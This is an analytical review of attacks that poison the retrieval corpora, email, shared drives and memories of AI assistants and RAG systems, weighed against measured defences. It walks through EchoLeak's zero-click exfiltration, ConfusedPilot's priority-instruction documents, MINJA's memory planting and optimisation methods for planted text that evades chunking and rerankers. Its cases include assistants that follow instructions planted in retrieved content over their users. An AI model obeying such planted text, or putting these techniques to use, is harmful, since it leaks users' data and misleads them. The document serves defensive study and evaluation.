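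An attacker who knows the topic can choose a page to target without knowing the exact question. Zhang and colleagues tested this without posting anything. They intercepted the search results and added about 13 words promoting a fictitious product or business to the snippet from one frequently retrieved page.

| Agent | Runs that retrieved the altered page | Reports that named the fictitious product | Share when the page was retrieved |
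|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The 38 to 51 percent in the paper's abstract matches the last column, so the success rate across all runs was lower. The test was also easier for the attacker than a real search, where a snippet has about 25 words chosen by the search engine and might never include the attacker's comment. In a second test, which added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads, the name still appeared in 18 to 31 percent of reports when the attacker altered three pages per topic.

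The simulation left out moderators, who are the main check on this route. A real comment has to stay up long enough for a search engine to index it. The product also matters. User-written pages made up 12.1 percent of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4 percent (3 of 748) from OpenAI's Deep Research, though an agent may also read pages it doesn't cite.

People have already tried this route. After an early version of the study came out, moderators of Reddit communities on medical supplements said they were seeing such attempts, and at least one community changed its moderation. Their accounts don't show whether the attempts affected any answers. Zhang and colleagues then simulated an attack on 460 supplement questions, and one of the agents recommended a non-existent compound in 10 percent of its reports.

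In a more public case, coordinated groups spread false claims that led DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). AdNews also describes a Reddit community devoted to such poisoning that gained 46,000 followers between January and August 2026. Most readers would recognise the rabies claim as false, but they would find a recommendation for an unfamiliar supplement much harder to judge.

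Attackers could also add text to a company's own corpus through reviews and support tickets. A shop that indexes reviews lets customers write to its corpus. A help desk that indexes old tickets may let anyone who files one do the same, depending largely on whether it indexes the customer's message or only the staff's answer. Both routes are plausible, but the evidence for forums is far better.

### Email to a workplace assistant

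Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats, so anyone who can email an employee may be able to add text to the material that Copilot searches. The message must first pass the company's spam filter, but it may well do so if it has no attachment or obvious malware.

The best-known case is EchoLeak, which the company Aim Security found in January 2025 and reported to Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from Aim's account:

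1. The attacker sends an employee a normal-looking email that contains instructions for Copilot.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work, and Copilot retrieves the email alongside internal documents.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and puts confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's software loads the image automatically, which sends the details to the attacker's server.

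The employee doesn't have to click on anything. Microsoft had a classifier for injected instructions, a filter for outside links and a list of sites that images could load from. The attack got past all three because its instructions were written as if for a human reader, its link used a format that the filter missed, and its request went through an approved Microsoft service.

Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its servers in May 2025, and Aim published the details on 11 June. Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it against customers. Reddy and Gujral still call it a "real-world" exploit because it worked on a commercial product. Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

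Other researchers have found similar flaws. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that also began with an email but needed the user to click a link. Researchers found it in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. In 2025, the ShadowLeak attack used hidden text in an email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research collect data from a connected Gmail account and send it out. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's company might have seen no trace of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August, and again there was no known campaign against users.

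All three attacks stole information, but each first had to get an outsider's text into the model's context. An attacker who only wanted to plant a false claim could use the same entry point without having to send any data out, so filters for links and images wouldn't catch the attack.

### Shared drives and insiders

An employee can usually save a file to a shared drive, and a workplace assistant may index it for everyone who has permission to read it. The main barriers to an attack are those permissions and the risk of being identified. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot with documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system.

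In a test set in a fictional clothing company, a saleswoman shared a false report that jacket sales had collapsed, although the manager's genuine report showed growth. When a director asked about sales, Copilot presented both reports and named who wrote them, so the director could see the conflict and the attack failed. Copilot left out the genuine report only after the saleswoman added an instruction that gave the false one priority over every other document. A further instruction made Copilot omit the citation, and a false confidentiality notice made it refuse to discuss the subject.

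A simple false document did not displace the accurate one in this product, which suggests that laboratory success rates may not carry over to deployed systems. However, the researchers didn't try the more persuasive texts of CorruptRAG or AuthChain.

RoyChowdhury and colleagues also measured how long Copilot kept using text after its removal, because it searches an index and not the files themselves.

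| Action | Time that Copilot kept using the text in answers |
|---|---|
| Deleting the planted document | 42 seconds |
| Editing the false text out of the planted document | 74 seconds |
| Deleting a genuine document | 164 seconds |
| Editing text out of a genuine document | 183 seconds |

During this window, Copilot could repeat the false figures and cite a link that no longer worked. An insider could therefore remove the evidence before anyone checked it, but would need good timing. A planted document with the priority instruction took between 74 and 406 seconds to affect answers, and the delay grew with the number of documents on the subject.

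The same delay means that if someone briefly shares a confidential file by mistake and then deletes it, Copilot may still reveal its contents to a person who never opened it.

The window of about three minutes can last much longer if nobody updates the index, as in Eric's refund test. False text can also survive in copies. If the director saves Copilot's answer in a new report, the false sales figures will carry the director's authority, and deleting the saleswoman's file won't remove them.

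### An agent's own memory

AgentPoison's attacker could write directly to an agent's memory. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that doesn't need this access. The attacker is an ordinary user who only sends requests, and the agent itself writes the poisoned records to its memory.

Suppose the attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data. The attacker asks a normal question about A and adds a claim that A's records are now stored under B. The agent follows this claim in its reasoning and saves the question and reasoning to memory. The attacker then repeats the request several times, removing more of the claim each time. The agent retrieves its earlier records as examples, so it keeps producing the same reasoning even as the claim shrinks. Eventually, the memory holds an ordinary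 question about A followed by reasoning that leads to B. When another user asks about A, the agent retrieves this record and may copy its reasoning.

| Task | Model | Planting succeeded | Later requests misdirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records, wrong patient | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Health records, wrong medicine | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| Online shopping, wrong item | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
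| Online shopping, wrong item | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions, wrong answer | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

On average, 98.2 percent of the planting attempts succeeded and 76.8 percent of later requests went wrong. However, the memories started with four records or none, and the attacker's 10 to 15 requests competed with only 30 to 50 honest ones. In a test on three of the patient pairs, raising the honest requests from 25 to 100 cut the success rate from 68.9 to 31.1 percent. For medicines and shopping, the rate stayed above 80 percent, so a larger memory protects some tasks much more than others.

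MINJA requires all users to share one memory. Dong and colleagues argue that shared memory is common, because agents need many examples, and that an attacker could take over the victim's account if memories were separate. But stealing an account is much harder than sending a few requests, so separate memories would remove most of MINJA's appeal to attackers, which is that any user can affect any other.

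These measures would not stop false memories that come from web pages, the delayed route that Lin and colleagues describe. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, from August 2026, describes an example from the security company Forcepoint. Invisible text on a page about travel disruption names a company as the official emergency booking provider. A month later, an AI assistant that read the page recommends that company to a user whose flight is cancelled.

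Forcepoint's case is a scenario, and MINJA is a laboratory demonstration. TechRadar reports that researchers have also demonstrated memory poisoning on commercial assistants, including ChatGPT and Gemini, but it cites a January 2026 paper that describes MINJA's test conditions as idealised. The evidence of real attacks is therefore much stronger for those made through public forums than for those made through agents' memories.

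### Collections that outsiders cannot write to

Zhang and colleagues note that free write access is often unrealistic for private or curated collections. If two editors approve every page of a hospital's guidelines, an attacker who wants to plant five texts per question would need an editor's help or login, or would have to place the false texts in a source that the editors trust and copy from. The attacker could instead supply a tampered retriever, which requires no write access.

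Signed collections are even harder to alter. The publisher records a cryptographic hash, a type of checksum, for each file and signs the list of hashes. Software that checks files against this list will reject any that have been altered. The maintainers of six image datasets began publishing such hashes after Carlini and colleagues reported their expired-domain attack. The check detects changes made after the publisher computed the hashes, but it doesn't detect false material that was already in a file.

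A hash check also rejects harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, because sites resize and re-encode images. Hashes therefore suit a fixed archive better than a corpus of live web pages, where outsiders can also add text most easily.

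## How well the attacks work on realistic systems

Many attack papers report success rates above 90 percent. A deployed system would fail that often only if it closely resembled the one in the laboratory. For one planted text and one question, the chance of a wrong answer is roughly a product:

$$P(\text{wrong answer}) = P(\text{text enters the corpus}) \times P(\text{it then reaches the generator}) \times P(\text{the generator then repeats it})$$

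Researchers plant the text themselves, so the first factor is one, and their usual test conditions keep the other two high. With invented chances of 50, 60 and 40 percent, the product would be 12 percent. The usual conditions are:

- The questions have short factual answers.
- The user types exactly the question that the attacker prepared for.
- The prompt tells the generator to rely on the retrieved text.
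- The generator is small or several years old.
- The system indexes the planted text whole, word for word.
- No reranker checks the results.

Researchers have since relaxed each of these, though mostly one or two at a time.

### Prompts that ask the model to check

Before designing their retriever-editing attack, Dai and colleagues measured how much the prompt affected five earlier attacks. They used Natural Questions, Contriever and five generators from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o mini, Qwen-Max, QwQ, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1. They started with a basic RAG prompt and added up to three common instructions, which were to give a short answer, to check the context for false information, and to use real-world knowledge.

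The table averages their results over the five generators. GASLITE is an attack that adds optimised tokens to make a text rank high.

| Attack | Short answer requested | No added instruction | Check the context and use real-world knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | 64.4% | 54.2% | 19.8% |
| False text alone | 56.8% | 43.4% | 16.2% |
| GASLITE | 82.2% | 59.4% | 28.4% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 82.8% | 61.8% | 26.8% |
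| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 82.0% | 61.4% | 23.2% |

Dai and colleagues summarise this as a fall from 82.3 to 22.3 percent. The 82.3 percent matches the average for only the last three attacks, which fell to 26.1 percent. The average for all five fell from 73.6 to 22.9 percent.

Even that comparison exaggerates the effect of the cautious instructions, because its baseline prompt asks for brevity and leaves the model little room to correct anything. With no added instruction, the average success rate was 56.0 percent. The two cautious instructions together cut that by more than half, and either one alone brought it down to between 32 and 35 percent. This is probably the most useful result in the study, because an operator can add such an instruction in a minute.

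Under the most cautious prompt, the attacks had an average success rate of 39 percent against GPT-4o mini, which many attack papers use, and 16 to 21 percent against the other four generators.

### Chunks and reworded questions

Research datasets mostly consist of short passages, so a planted text stays in one piece. Real systems cut long documents into chunks, which may split the false claim. *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested earlier attacks under these conditions, planting one text per question in a system that used 128-token chunks and gave the generator the top three.

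AuthChain, the best of the four earlier attacks, succeeded 54 percent of the time with Llama 3 8B as the generator and questions about the Harry Potter books. When the researchers also reworded the questions, the earlier attacks' success rates fell by another 40 to 50 percent.

Hu and colleagues then built an attack for these conditions. They fine-tuned a language model with only 0.6 billion parameters to write planted texts. Training rewards a text for resembling the question, for making a stand-in generator give the false answer, for doing both when the question is reworded, and for reading fluently. To prepare for chunking, the software splits each text at a random point into $p_1$ and $p_2$ and rewards the better part:

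$$R_{\text{split}} = \max\big(R(p_1),\ R(p_2)\big)$$

A text scores well if either part can work without the other, so the scoring favours texts that repeat the claim. In one published example, the false answer appears three times in about 20 words. The attacker needs no access to the target system. This attack succeeded on 88 percent of the Harry Potter questions and lost only 7 percent when the researchers reworded them. Success stayed between 86 and 92 percent across several generators, including Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025.

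*Confundo* also includes questions without a short factual answer. On controversial topics, its planted texts raised the share of negative answers from 6 percent to 60 percent with Qwen3 8B, while two other attacks designed for that purpose reached at most 10 percent. A sentiment classifier scored the answers, so the figures measure negative tone, which is not quite the same as the opinion the attacker wanted. Still, they don't suggest that open questions are safer in general.

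### Rerankers

A reranker may notice that a planted text starts with a copied question and then changes style. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested this on 500 Natural Questions queries with five planted texts each. The retriever fetched 100 candidates, and one of two small rerankers, MiniLM or ELECTRA, picked the final five. The researchers had fine-tuned both rerankers on clean data only. These are the success rates with Llama 3 8B:

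| Attack | No reranker | MiniLM | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | 67.2% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| False text alone | 37.0% | 27.6% | 30.2% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 72.6% | 34.8% | 31.6% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 44.2% | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| CorruptRAG, template | 85.8% | 3.0% | 7.0% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 85.0% | 27.2% | 27.4% |
| P²A (new, black-box) | 91.8% | 63.0% | 66.8% |
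| P³A (new, white-box) | 82.2% | 72.2% | 71.0% |

CorruptRAG's template was among the most effective attacks without a reranker, but adding one made it nearly useless. Among the earlier attacks, a false paragraph that didn't copy the question lost the least effectiveness when a reranker was added.

But an ordinary reranker may not help this much. Yang and colleagues describe an extra step that appends the user's question to every candidate before reranking. This cancels the advantage of a planted text that already contains the question, but most deployed systems presumably don't do it. In *Confundo*, a public reranker without special tuning made little difference, and AuthChain still succeeded 55 percent of the time, about the same as without it.

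The new attacks recover most of the loss. P²A keeps *PoisonedRAG*'s structure of a question followed by a false paragraph, but requires the paragraph to state the answer first, sound like an encyclopedia, give supporting context and stay on the subject. P³A then uses the reranker's weights to change about five characters per text. With only one planted text per question, P³A succeeded on 58.6 percent of Natural Questions targets and 31.6 percent of MS-MARCO targets.

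In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026), adding chunking and reranking together cut the success rate of black-box *PoisonedRAG* from 88.2 to 13.3 percent with GPT-4o on Natural Questions. An attack optimised for both steps, using stand-in models of the same types as the victim's, reached 92.2 percent. A version optimised only for retrieval reached 14.2 percent, so ranking high in the first search helps an attacker little if later steps discard the text.

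### More correct text in the corpus

In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) compared 13 attacks and seven defences on the same questions. Their main system retrieved the top five texts with Contriever and generated answers with GPT-4o mini. They started with five standard datasets and made two larger versions of each by adding more texts that contain the correct answers. The table shows success rates for nine of the attacks on Natural Questions. The attacks in the last four rows are meant to make the system refuse to answer, the last three only when a trigger appears.

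| Attack | Original corpus | Some correct texts added | Many correct texts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 64% | 15% | 5% |
| Planted instruction, white-box | 97% | 14% | 10% |
| CorruptRAG, template | 89% | 14% | 0% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| Blocker document | 87% | 5% | 4% |
| AgentPoison | 99% | 5% | 3% |
| BadRAG | 35% | 1% | 1% |
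| Phantom | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the original corpus, most questions retrieved only one correct text, which left four places for planted ones. In the enlarged versions, correct texts took most of the places, and any planted text retrieved had to compete with them. The rewritten CorruptRAG text held up best because it includes a reason to reject the competing answers. It still succeeded 44 percent of the time on the larger MS-MARCO corpus.

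The enlarged corpora are a fair model for facts that many pages repeat, but the original corpus is a closer comparison for a fact that appears in a single file.

Two of the benchmark's results disagree with other papers. Rewording the questions had little effect: black-box *PoisonedRAG* stayed at 62 percent, and the rewritten CorruptRAG fell from 88 to 83 percent. *Confundo* reported large losses, but it tested a system with chunking and only three retrieved texts. Rewording may have weakened the attack more there because the planted text had already lost part of its content.

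Phantom's planted text never reached the top five on any dataset, which is harder to explain. Part of the reason may be that the benchmark ranked passages by cosine similarity. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks optimised against a known retriever do better when the system uses the dot product. The benchmark also used its own trigger questions. At the least, Phantom seems sensitive to details of the system that an outsider may not know.

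The researchers repeated the attacks with ten generators from several companies. All were vulnerable, but Claude (they cite Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025) was markedly more resistant than the rest, especially to attacks that push a false answer. The choice of generator therefore affects how well the attacks work, and a model's general ability doesn't predict its resistance well.

Planted texts written for a simple RAG system also worked on most of six more elaborate designs. One of these, FLARE, resisted well because it skips the search when the model already knows the answer, but this doesn't protect other questions. The attacks also succeeded less often in conversations, because the system rewrote each question using the earlier turns and the rewritten question often no longer matched the planted text.

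### The same poison in four designs

Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, compared four system designs that all used GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, and searched the same 2.68 million Wikipedia passages. Korn planted one text per question and kept only the 921 questions for which a correct passage normally ranked in the top ten search results, so every design had correct evidence available.

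The first design is ordinary RAG, which retrieves ten passages and answers once. In the second, an agent decides when to search again and what query to use. The third, MADAM-RAG, gives each passage to a separate copy of the model, has the copies debate, and then has another copy write the answer. The fourth, a recursive language model, collects every passage, typically about 2,600 in total, from the relevant articles and writes code to search and compare them.

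The two planted texts were a plain false passage and a rewritten CorruptRAG text. The attack columns include only questions that the design answered correctly without poison and for which the planted text reached the model.

| Design | Correct without poison | Plain false passage succeeds | CorruptRAG succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agent | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% |
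| Debate | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The first row suggests that better models will not solve the problem by themselves. GPT-5-mini repeated the attacker's answer four times out of five even though only one of the ten passages was poisoned. The plain false passage did much less harm, and it reached the top ten for only about 61.5 percent of questions in the first three designs. With ordinary RAG, claiming that other sources are out of date raised the success rate by more than 30 points over stating a falsehood alone.

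Results differ widely between designs, but the experiment can't isolate the cause. The recursive design processes one false passage among thousands instead of among ten, so its advantage may come from the extra evidence, the way it compares passages, or both. The agent can also gather more correct passages by searching again. MADAM-RAG did badly partly because it often gave no definite answer. Even with a clean corpus, it failed to answer 41.4 percent of questions. Korn rebuilt it with a different model from the one used in the original and warns that this may understate what the design can do.

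The attacker also knew nothing about the designs. Attacks might succeed more often with a text written to stay effective across repeated searches, or with several texts that support the same claim.

### Which results use current models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models released before 2026. The reranker study used small generators from 2024. The other attack studies, including those published in 2026, used generators from 2025 or earlier.

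The exception, *RAGSTRESS* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026), doesn't involve an attacker. It tested how five models handle a corpus that has decayed through ordinary errors. Yang, Ma and Du turned multiple-choice exam questions into short articles and had a language model corrupt them. One of the five models was Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and its prompt included no instruction to distrust anything.

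| Generator | No documents | Correct documents | Documents with a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 99.7% | 73–76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 99.4% | 51–53% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1% | 99.9% | 50–51% |
| Qwen3 32B | 83.1% | 100.0% | 29–31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 98.6% | 25–28% |

The figures are shares of correct answers. Opus 4.6 did far better than the others when every document was false, even though Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 answered more questions correctly without documents. This suggests that some newer models have become better at rejecting false text, and that this ability is separate from recalling the answer. When the corpus mixed correct and corrupted articles, Opus 4.6 answered 95.0 percent of questions correctly. About 79 percent of the retrieved texts were corrupted in some way, but many of the corruptions left the right answer intact.

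The result does not establish resistance to poisoning, because the false articles were not written to outrank honest ones or discredit them. GPT-5-mini's results show how much more effective persuasive text can make an attack. None of these studies tested the leading attacks against the strongest models of late 2026.

### How much comfort the lower rates give

One reply to the critics is that attackers adapt. Newer attacks regained most of the effectiveness that older ones had lost to cautious prompts, chunking, reworded questions and rerankers. The studies of these attacks report no such recovery against a corpus with many correct texts or against Korn's alternative designs. The reply is also weaker for systems that combine several obstacles, since researchers designed each new attack for only one or two of them. Some of the newer attacks also require more of the attacker. P³A needs a reranker's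 weights, though it partly transfers from one reranker to another. Dai and colleagues' attack needs the victim to install an altered retriever. *Confundo* and P²A are more worrying because they need neither.

A low success rate, measured per question, can also harm many people on a busy system. Suppose an attacker targets 100 questions and succeeds on 20. If 1,000 people ask each question and the system answers them all alike, 20,000 people get a false answer. On a public system, the attacker can also ask the questions, see which texts worked, and rewrite the ones that failed.

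The reassuring results mostly concern public facts, which is their most serious limit. A cautious prompt works when the model can already answer correctly without the documents and can detect that they conflict with its answer. The model can't do this for a company's current refund period or a regulation amended last month. With false documents, Opus 4.6 was about as accurate as it was with none, as one would expect if it mostly relied on its training. In He's tests on building regulations, every answer repeated the forged amendments, which were dated 2026 and so couldn't be checked against any model's training data.

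Instructing the model to rely more on its training data would not solve this. A genuine amendment also contradicts that data, so a model that rejected every document that conflicted with it would reject the updates the operator installed RAG to provide.

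## Defences against planted documents

An operator can try to stop a planted document when it enters the corpus, when the retriever returns it, when the generator reads it, or after a user reports a wrong answer. In the 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, defences that change the prompt or the retrieval process worked against attacks that make a system refuse, but did little against attacks that make it give false answers. Filters meant to detect planted text made almost no difference to most attacks. Hybrid defences did best, but only partly reduced the attacks' effect.

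Many defences also assume that most of the retrieved passages were not planted. If the system retrieves five passages, an attacker who gets three planted texts among them breaks that assumption.

### Checks before indexing

The most direct defence keeps untrusted text out of the corpus. A provenance check, which establishes where a document came from, could work like this:

1. The indexing software records each document's source, the account that submitted it and a hash of its text.
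2. It compares the source with a list of approved ones and, for a signed collection, compares the hash with the publisher's list.
3. It sends any document that fails to a human reviewer.
4. It attaches the record to every passage cut from the document, so that the operator can later remove everything from a bad source.

Access control limits who can submit documents, but the search software may not provide it. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *TriShieldRAG* that FAISS, a common library for vector search, doesn't track who owns a document or restrict who can add one. The surrounding application has to enforce those rules.

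These checks don't depend on how many texts an attacker plants, and a provenance filter was the most useful defence in He's tests on building regulations. But they establish where a text came from, not whether it is true. A well-timed Wikipedia edit can pass because it comes from an approved source, and an insider's text can pass because the insider has a valid login. An insider can also change one number in a genuine document, such as a tax deduction from $15,000 to $15,500. Mohanty and colleagues describe a system for this case, RAGShield, which checks the numbers against several official sources. Filters that compare vectors won't detect such an edit because it barely moves the document's vector (the old and new versions had a cosine similarity above 0.999).

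An approved list also excludes most of what a system that searches the open web is supposed to find.

### Why rewording and perplexity filters failed

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou and colleagues tested some simple defences against their attack. One was to have a language model reword the user's question before searching, so that the question no longer matched the copy of it in the planted text. Mohanty and colleagues report that the attack still succeeded 79 to 93 percent of the time. A dense retriever matches meaning, and rewording barely changes the question's meaning, so the question's vector stays close to the planted text's.

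Another defence was to remove texts with high perplexity, a measure of unpredictability. This might catch the jumbled openings of the white-box attack, but the false paragraphs are fluent because a language model wrote them. The filter's AUC, the probability that it rates a random planted text as more suspicious than a random clean one, was 0.25 on Natural Questions and 0.12 on MS-MARCO. Guessing would score 0.5, so the filter usually rated the clean text as more suspicious. Reversing the filter to remove unusually fluent text would penalise well-edited pages, and an attacker could avoid it by making the planted text slightly less fluent.

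Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) later found similar results in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, where they set the filter's threshold so that 90 percent of clean texts would pass. The filter missed every black-box *PoisonedRAG* text on Natural Questions, 46 percent on HotpotQA and 56 percent on MS-MARCO.

Removing exact duplicates did nothing at all, because the language model writes each planted text separately and no two are identical.

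### Removing clusters of similar passages

Planted texts for one question may not be identical, but they all make the same claim and aim at the same point in the vector space. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, used this similarity against the attacker. Their defence has two stages, clustering and a comparison with what the generator already knows:

1. An algorithm called K-means splits the retrieved passages into two groups according to their vectors.
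2. The software removes a group that is very tight, but first checks how much wording its members share. This protects honest passages that happen to be grouped with a single planted one.
3. The generator writes down what it knows about the question from training.
4. It compares this with the remaining passages, merges claims that agree, and discards conflicting or irrelevant ones.
5. It answers from whichever source seems more reliable, its own knowledge or the merged passages.

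The table gives *PoisonedRAG*'s success rates on Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B.

| Planted share of the retrieved texts | No defence | Clustering only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| 40% | 93% | 2% | 1% |
| 60% | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| 80% | 98% | 19% | 1% |
| 100% | 98% | 6% | 2% |

Clustering provides most of the protection when there are several planted texts, but a single planted text has no others to cluster with, so the second stage has to stop the attack. Like a cautious prompt, that stage works only if the generator already knows the answer. Llama 3.1 8B answered 70 percent of these questions correctly without any documents.

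With no attack, clustering alone lowered accuracy from 71 to 65 percent, presumably because it sometimes removed useful passages. With both stages, accuracy rose to 82 percent. The full defence takes about twice as long as ordinary RAG and makes three model calls instead of one.

The clustering stage relies on planted texts resembling each other more than honest ones do. Clustering in *SeCon-RAG* (2025), a later defence, relies on this too. An attacker can respond by varying the planted texts. When Zhou and colleagues tried this with texts that differed in meaning, logic and style, the attack succeeded at most 9 percent of the time. But they report only the combined result for both stages, so the second stage may have made up for a failure of clustering. Honest passages can also be very alike, for example when many news sites carry the same agency report.

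### Answering from each passage separately

RobustRAG, the defence in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), doesn't try to identify planted passages. It limits how much any one passage can influence the answer. The generator answers the question from each passage alone, so a planted passage can corrupt only its own answer. The software then counts the keywords in these answers, at most once per answer. It keeps those whose count reaches a threshold:

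$$\mu = \min(\alpha n,\ \beta)$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers other than "I don't know", and the operator chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Finally, the generator answers the question again, using only the surviving keywords instead of the passages.

Suppose that k is five, the question asks for the capital of Australia, and a planted passage ranks first.

| Passage | Answer from this passage alone | Keywords |
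|---|---|---|
| 1 (planted) | Sydney | Sydney |
| 2 | Canberra | Canberra |
| 3 | The federal capital is Canberra | federal capital, Canberra |
| 4 | I don't know | none |
| 5 | Canberra | Canberra |

Four passages gave an answer, so with $\alpha$ at 0.4 and $\beta$ at 3, the threshold is 1.6. Only "Canberra", with a count of three, meets it, since "Sydney" and "federal capital" have a count of one each. The generator therefore receives the question with the single word "Canberra".

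The threshold has to suit the number of passages. Xiang and colleagues normally retrieved ten and set $\alpha$ to 0.2 for short answers. In this five-passage example, that setting would give a threshold of 0.8, and "Sydney" would survive. The defence would also fail here if a second planted passage displaced passage 5. "Sydney" and "Canberra" would then have two votes each, and both would reach the generator.

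### What the certificate guarantees

Isolation makes it possible to prove that some answers are safe from any planted text. In the example, the attacker can write anything in one passage but can't change the four honest ones. The attacker therefore can't lower the count for "Canberra", and can't raise the count for "Sydney" above one because no answer from an honest passage mentions it. The attacker can change the outcome only for "federal capital", which one more vote would bring above the threshold.

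The final prompt can therefore contain only one of two sets of keywords: "Canberra" alone, or "Canberra" and "federal capital". If the generator answers correctly with each, no single planted passage can change the result. If the answer from a clean passage had been "Canberra, not Sydney", the attacker could have raised the count for "Sydney" to two, and the proof would depend on how the generator handled a prompt containing both names.

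In general, the method lists the set $\mathcal{R}$ of all answers that an attacker could cause with $k'$ planted passages, scores each against the correct answer $a$, and takes the lowest score:

$$\tau = \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} M(r, a)$$

For questions with short answers, $M$ is one for a right answer and zero for a wrong one, so the certificate holds when $\tau$ is one. With one planted passage among ten, Xiang and colleagues certified 26 to 38 percent of short-answer questions and 69 to 71 percent of multiple-choice ones, using two small models. The other questions aren't necessarily vulnerable, because the proof covers the worst case. In actual attacks, the defence reduced success rates as high as 97 percent to 15 percent or less.

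The certificate holds only up to the chosen number of planted passages, and with five out of ten planted, it covered no questions. Computing it requires the correct answer and a set of passages known to be benign, so an operator can do this for a test set but not for a live question. It also protects an answer only if enough benign passages contain that answer.

Isolation also makes it harder to answer questions that need facts from several passages. For the same reason, it should block InceptionRAG, which splits a false claim between two texts, neither of which gives the false answer alone. An operator can recover some accuracy by putting passages into small groups, but each planted passage then corrupts a whole group.

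Tests of RobustRAG differ on how much it reduces accuracy and speed. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, it lowered Llama 2 7B's accuracy on Natural Questions only from 57 to 56 percent and took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 76 to 45 percent on Natural Questions and from 82 to 54 percent on HotpotQA, and with Llama 3.1 8B the defence took 11 to 12 times as long. Running the separate calls in parallel may explain much of the difference in speed, and the accuracy may depend on how well the thresholds suit the system. Zhou and colleagues also confirmed RobustRAG's main weakness, finding that *PoisonedRAG*'s success rate against it rose from 27 to 83 percent as the planted share of the retrieved texts rose from 20 to 100 percent.

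### Detecting poison inside the generator

A language model's activations are the numbers that it computes internally while processing text. Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *RevPRAG*, found that these numbers differ when the model is about to repeat a planted answer, and they trained a detector to recognise the difference:

1. They attacked a RAG system themselves and kept the cases in which it gave the attacker's answer, along with cases in which it answered correctly from honest text.
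2. For each case, they recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, in every layer of the model.
3. They trained a small neural network to place cases of the same type close together and cases of different types far apart.
4. For a new question, the detector finds the nearest of about 100 labelled examples and gives the new case the same label.

Across three datasets and five generators, the detector caught 97 to 99.9 percent of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 0.1 to 7 percent of correct ones. Each check took about two milliseconds, and the generator's answers didn't change.

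The detector needs access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model can't run it without the provider's help. It also relies on future attacks leaving the same traces as the training examples. Tan and colleagues tested three ways of writing planted text but no attack designed to evade the detector, and they acknowledge that publishing their code may lead to one. The comparison also left out correct answers based on honest documents that contradict the model's training. If the detector is partly responding to that contradiction, it would raise false alarms about genuine updates.

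Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, avoid training a detector. Their method, TRACE, looks for words that strongly influence the generator and recur across the retrieved texts. It measures the influence of a token with vector $x_i$ on a fixed phrase $y$, "Yes, the answer is:":

$$\text{Influence}(x_i) = \left\lVert \nabla_{x_i} \log P(y \mid x_{1:n}) \right\rVert_2$$

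TRACE measures a token's influence by the length of the gradient, which shows how much a small change in the token's vector would change the probability of a fixed phrase. It takes the five most influential tokens in each retrieved text, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question. If the same word or phrase appears in at least three or four of the five texts, it becomes a suspect. TRACE then repeats the measurement with the suspect in place of the fixed phrase, and raises an alarm if influential tokens again recur across texts.

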